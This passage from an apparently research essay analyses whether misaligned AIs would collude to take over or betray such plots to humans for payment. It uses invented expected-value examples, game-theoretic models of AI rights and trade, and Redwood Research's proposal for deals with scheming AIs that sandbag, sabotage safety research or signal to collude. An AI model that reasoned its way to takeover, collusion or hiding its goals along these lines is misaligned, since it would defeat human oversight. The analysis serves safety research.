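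Ruthenis's version is easier to test because it depends on how often the parties communicate, not on abilities that only a superintelligence would have. Researchers could adapt the game that Godazgar and colleagues used, in which two players can make a deal without the third. Two language models could play with one person, and the researchers could vary how many messages the models exchange before the person can reply. If the models left the person out more often when they could exchange more messages, that would support Ruthenis's version. If they still left the person out when all three could communicate equally often, there would have to be another cause, such as a preference for other AIs or the person asking for too much.

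## Whether humans could offer an AI a better deal than other AIs could

An alliance of AIs against people might fall apart if people could pay one of its members to report the others. Suppose a misaligned AI is too weak to take over alone. It can join other AIs in a plot and hope for a share of what they seize, or it can expose the plot in return for a payment. Its choice depends on the size and likelihood of each reward, and on how much more it values a large reward than a small one.

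### A choice between two coalitions

The numbers in this example are invented. Four AIs plan a takeover that has a 50% chance of success if nobody reports it. They agree to divide the world's resources equally, but each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the others would keep this promise. People offer 5% of all resources to an AI that exposes the plot, and the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they would pay. In every other case, it gets nothing.

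Joining the plot gives the AI a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of a 25% share, for an average share of 0.3 × 25 = 7.5%. Reporting it gives a 90% chance of a 5% share, for an average of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5%. An AI that values a share in proportion to its size will therefore join.

An AI might instead have diminishing returns, so that each extra unit adds less value than the one before. If it values a share at its square root, it needs four times as much to be twice as satisfied. Joining the plot is then worth 0.3 × √25 = 1.5 and reporting it is worth 0.9 × √5 ≈ 2.0, so the AI reports it.

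| How the AI values resources | Value of joining | Value of reporting for 5% | Human payment that would match the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its share | 7.5 | 4.5 | 8.3% |
| At the square root of its share | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8% |
| Wants 1% and has no use for more | 0.3 | 0.9 | Any offer of 1% beats it |

Trust matters most for AIs with diminishing returns to resources. If the AI's confidence that people will pay falls from 90% to 45%, the matching payment doubles to 16.7% for an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, but quadruples to 11.1% for one that values them by the square root of their amount. The AI that wants only 1% still prefers to report, but no payment could persuade it to do so if its confidence fell below 30%.

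The other AIs could respond by promising the doubtful member more. But if one report is enough to ruin the plot, people need to win over only the member who would accept the least. If four AIs divide the resources, at least one gets 25% or less. With ten AIs, at least one gets 10% or less, and people could tempt it by offering just over 3.3%, even if it valued resources in proportion to their amount. This is a version of Drexler's argument that large conspiracies are more likely to include a defector.

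### Whether people would make the offer, and whether an AI would believe it

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposted Vitalik Buterin's critique of the AI 2027 scenario, which argued that people could defend themselves better than the scenario assumes. Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that several superintelligences, if all were misaligned, would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

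A commenter called GideonF found this less obvious, because one AI might get more by helping people defeat two others in return for, say, 80% of all future resources than by taking a third. Elsewhere in the discussion, Tom Davidson similarly asked why the AIs would collude with each other and not with some group of humans, since a single faction that sided with people could expose all the rest.

Finnveden, who had written about offering deals to AIs, supported trying them but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected widely deployed AIs to find some way to communicate with each other. Davidson answered that they could communicate with people just as well. This removes AIs' advantage in bargaining with each other only if being able to communicate is enough. If Ruthenis is right that frequent contact helps powerful parties ally, AIs that exchange messages faster than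 people can would still have an advantage.

Davidson thought people's promises would be more credible than the plotting AIs'. People can rely on courts that they are committed to upholding, while the AIs would be planning to break the law and deceive people to gain power. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win. Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises and to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. In the example above, an arrangement that made the equal split certain would raise the value of joining for the square-root AI from 1.5 to 2.5, more than the 2.0 it gets for reporting. Davidson replied that people could use both courts and such arrangements, though he accepted that AIs might be more willing to set them up.

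Ruthenis raised the opposite problem of whether people could trust the AI. Like Yudkowsky, he thought people couldn't verify a deal with a superintelligence. He expected it to betray people once they were no longer useful, and to supply tools with hidden faults if they asked for ways to check its promises. This objection is strongest when people need the AI's help for a long time. Paying an AI for evidence of a plot requires less trust, because people can examine the evidence before they pay, provided they can understand it.

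Finnveden doubted that humans could offer an AI a better deal than other AIs could. He thought that once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge which AIs were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave people in control. If people believe a true report only half the time, and the AI gets nothing otherwise, the value of reporting for the square-root AI falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so it joins the plot. Davidson hoped that some evidence would be simple, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers, but he accepted that plotters might choose plans that another AI would find hard to explain to people.

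They also disagreed about whether people would offer enough. Finnveden put the chance of people making credible offers of a large share of future resources below 50%, even if such offers could prevent a takeover. Giving away that much would also be a serious loss. Davidson replied that an AI with diminishing returns to resources would accept much less, and that a few people could make the payment without everyone's agreement. Finnveden answered that a few people would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's support, though a large Bitcoin wallet might satisfy an AI that wanted little.

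Davidson eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might not. So even if humans could make an AI a good offer, they might not do so in time.

### Trade as a reason not to fight

People could also change what every AI expects from living alongside them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, because these rights would make humans safer whether or not AIs can suffer.

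They start with a game in which humans and AIs either attack or leave each other alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining a misaligned AI, which the AI's owner may legally do today.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

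This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also argues that threats give AIs a reason to hide their goals, and that they work only while people know more and have more power than the AIs.

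Humans could instead promise not to shut AIs down, which might require little of them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that compares cooperating with seizing control. Suppose the AI earns 1 point per step and values each step 1% less than the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step, it can expect about 50 points from cooperating. Seizing control would bring 99 points minus any points lost by making the attempt, so it is worthwhile if that loss is less than about 49. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.1%, cooperating would be worth about 91 points, and the loss would have to be less than 8. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If it had an 80% chance of success and failure brought no points, seizing control would be worth only about 79 points even if the attempt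 itself lost the AI nothing. That is less than the value of cooperating at the lower shutdown risk.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that AIs would believe such a promise, because people would lose by keeping it whenever they wanted to replace an AI. The promise may also offer too little. In their game, it has to leave an obedient AI with more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people with more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. This is possible if an unopposed attack yields 5,000, which could be divided into 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people. If the attack yields only 3,999, no division works, because the two sides together need more than 4,000.

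Humans and AIs could both gain from trade. A court could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time, whereas a contract not to attack would be worthless because the winner could destroy the courts that enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, every trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking. They also cite evidence from human conflicts, including a randomised experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

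The result depends heavily on how much the AI values later trades. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the calculation and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counts 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points, so no number of trades would make peace better than a successful attack. The same is true if the AI expects people to have nothing left to sell after 1,000 trades.

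People might still have something to sell after AIs surpass them at every task. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its machines and save its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would gain by taking the energy and letting them starve.

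Even valuable trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, and an AI thinks people will choose it with probability p. Attacking gets the AI 5,000 points if people trade and 1,000 if they attack too, for an expected value of 1,000 + 4,000p. Trading has an expected value of 6,000p, so the AI will trade only if p is above 50%. If trade were worth 10,000 points, p would only have to be above about 17%. Larger gains from trade can therefore make up for some distrust, but not for total distrust.

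Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, which is their most important simplification for the question of alliances. It means that no other AI can bid against people and no AI can betray a plot. They think this may be realistic when the first human-level AI appears, if its copies share the same goals and can coordinate. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely, because a large coordinated population might no longer gain enough from peace. With several separate AIs, property rights could make betraying a plot more attractive, since an AI that owned property would have a reason to protect the courts from the others, provided it believed the courts would protect it after the danger had passed.

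### Deals with AIs that cannot yet take over

*Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) proposes offering deals to schemers, which are AIs that strategically hide their misaligned goals, before any AI is strong enough to take over. An early schemer has less than about a 1% chance of gaining substantial control over the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals. It expects its developer to replace it soon with a more capable model.

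Such an AI has few good alternatives to a deal. It could hope that its successor will have the same goals, but a different training process might produce different ones. It could help its successor take over and hope for a reward, but the two can't agree on terms in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet. Or it could secretly try to shape the successor's goals, but its own developer failed at the same task. People can negotiate with the early AI now, so they have the advantage in communication here.

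Even an AI that values twice the resources exactly twice as much might accept a deal with people. Suppose, as an invented example, that without a deal people have a 70% chance of staying in control, a later AI has a 29% chance of taking over, and the early AI has a 1% chance. With the early AI's help, people's chance rises to 90% and the later AI's falls to 10%. People promise the early AI 2% of all resources if they stay in control, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will keep this promise. The early AI can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2% = 1.44% of all resources, compared with 1% without the deal. People who keep the promise can expect 0.9 × 98% = 88.2%, compared with 70%.

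In return, the AI could demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, reveal security flaws, or explain the signals that copies use to collude. Redwood Research suggests paying through a foundation, because an AI is not a legal person and can't enforce a contract itself. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The developer donates money to the foundation for the benefit of a particular AI.
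2. Trustees represent the AI's interests, within the law and without endangering people.
3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that it knows the terms in later conversations.
4. The AI can spend part of the money when people verify part of its help, as long as the spending is harmless.
5. The foundation invests the rest until better tools can show whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

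Delaying the reward lets people compensate an AI for help that they can't check immediately, such as not sabotaging research. It also gives the AI a stake in people remaining in control. It won't work with an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources soon, and it requires the developer to keep good records of what the AI did.

### What would make the offer believable

An AI that reveals its misalignment gives away its most valuable secret, and by default it forgets the negotiation while the developer remembers. It therefore has reason to say nothing unless it trusts the developer not to exploit what the AI reveals. Redwood Research recommends promising compensation for disclosure and paying right away whenever people can verify the help immediately. An independent foundation with money already set aside would also help, because the AI would depend less on its developer's goodwill.

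Developers also damage their credibility when they tell AIs falsehoods, as they often do in tests and training. To address this, Redwood Research suggests a marker that only the developer can insert in a prompt, with a rule that the developer never lies when the marker is present. A larger offer can compensate for some doubt, but an implausibly large one may look like another test.

Humans would also have reasons to doubt a deal with an AI. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that an early AI could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get better terms, which would delay progress unnecessarily. The reader also questioned whether two misaligned AIs would usually have different goals. If an early AI expects its successor to share its goals, it can get much of what it wants without a deal. Redwood Research suggests changing major parts of the training process between models to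 make shared goals less likely.

An AI might also accept a deal it can't keep. It might agree in one conversation and ignore the agreement in others, or agree even though it had never been scheming and had nothing to reveal. Redwood Research would generally pay only AIs that were scheming and able to help, though paying others might sometimes set a useful precedent.

### Making real offers to present models

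Researchers can test parts of this proposal now. Redwood Research suggests training models to underperform deliberately, then checking whether a deal makes them stop. It wants researchers to honour those deals, to learn how models respond to real payments and to build a record that later models can read. A hypothetical offer is a weaker test, because a model loses nothing by accepting it and gets no evidence about whether people keep their promises.

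No agent reported the Hugging Face attack to a person, which suggests another experiment. Researchers could give some groups of agents a private channel to a human, give others the same channel and a real payment for accurate reports, and give the rest neither. If the channel alone led agents to report, the main obstacle was lack of access to a human, but if they reported only when paid, they needed an incentive.

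Researchers could compare human and AI offers by letting a model choose between helping a person and helping another AI, with equal payment and an equal chance of receiving it. They could then make the other AI less reliable, raise the payment it offers, or swap the two offers. A model that followed the better terms would accept a human's offer when it was better. If the model kept choosing the AI even when the AI's terms were worse, people would have to pay extra to win its help.
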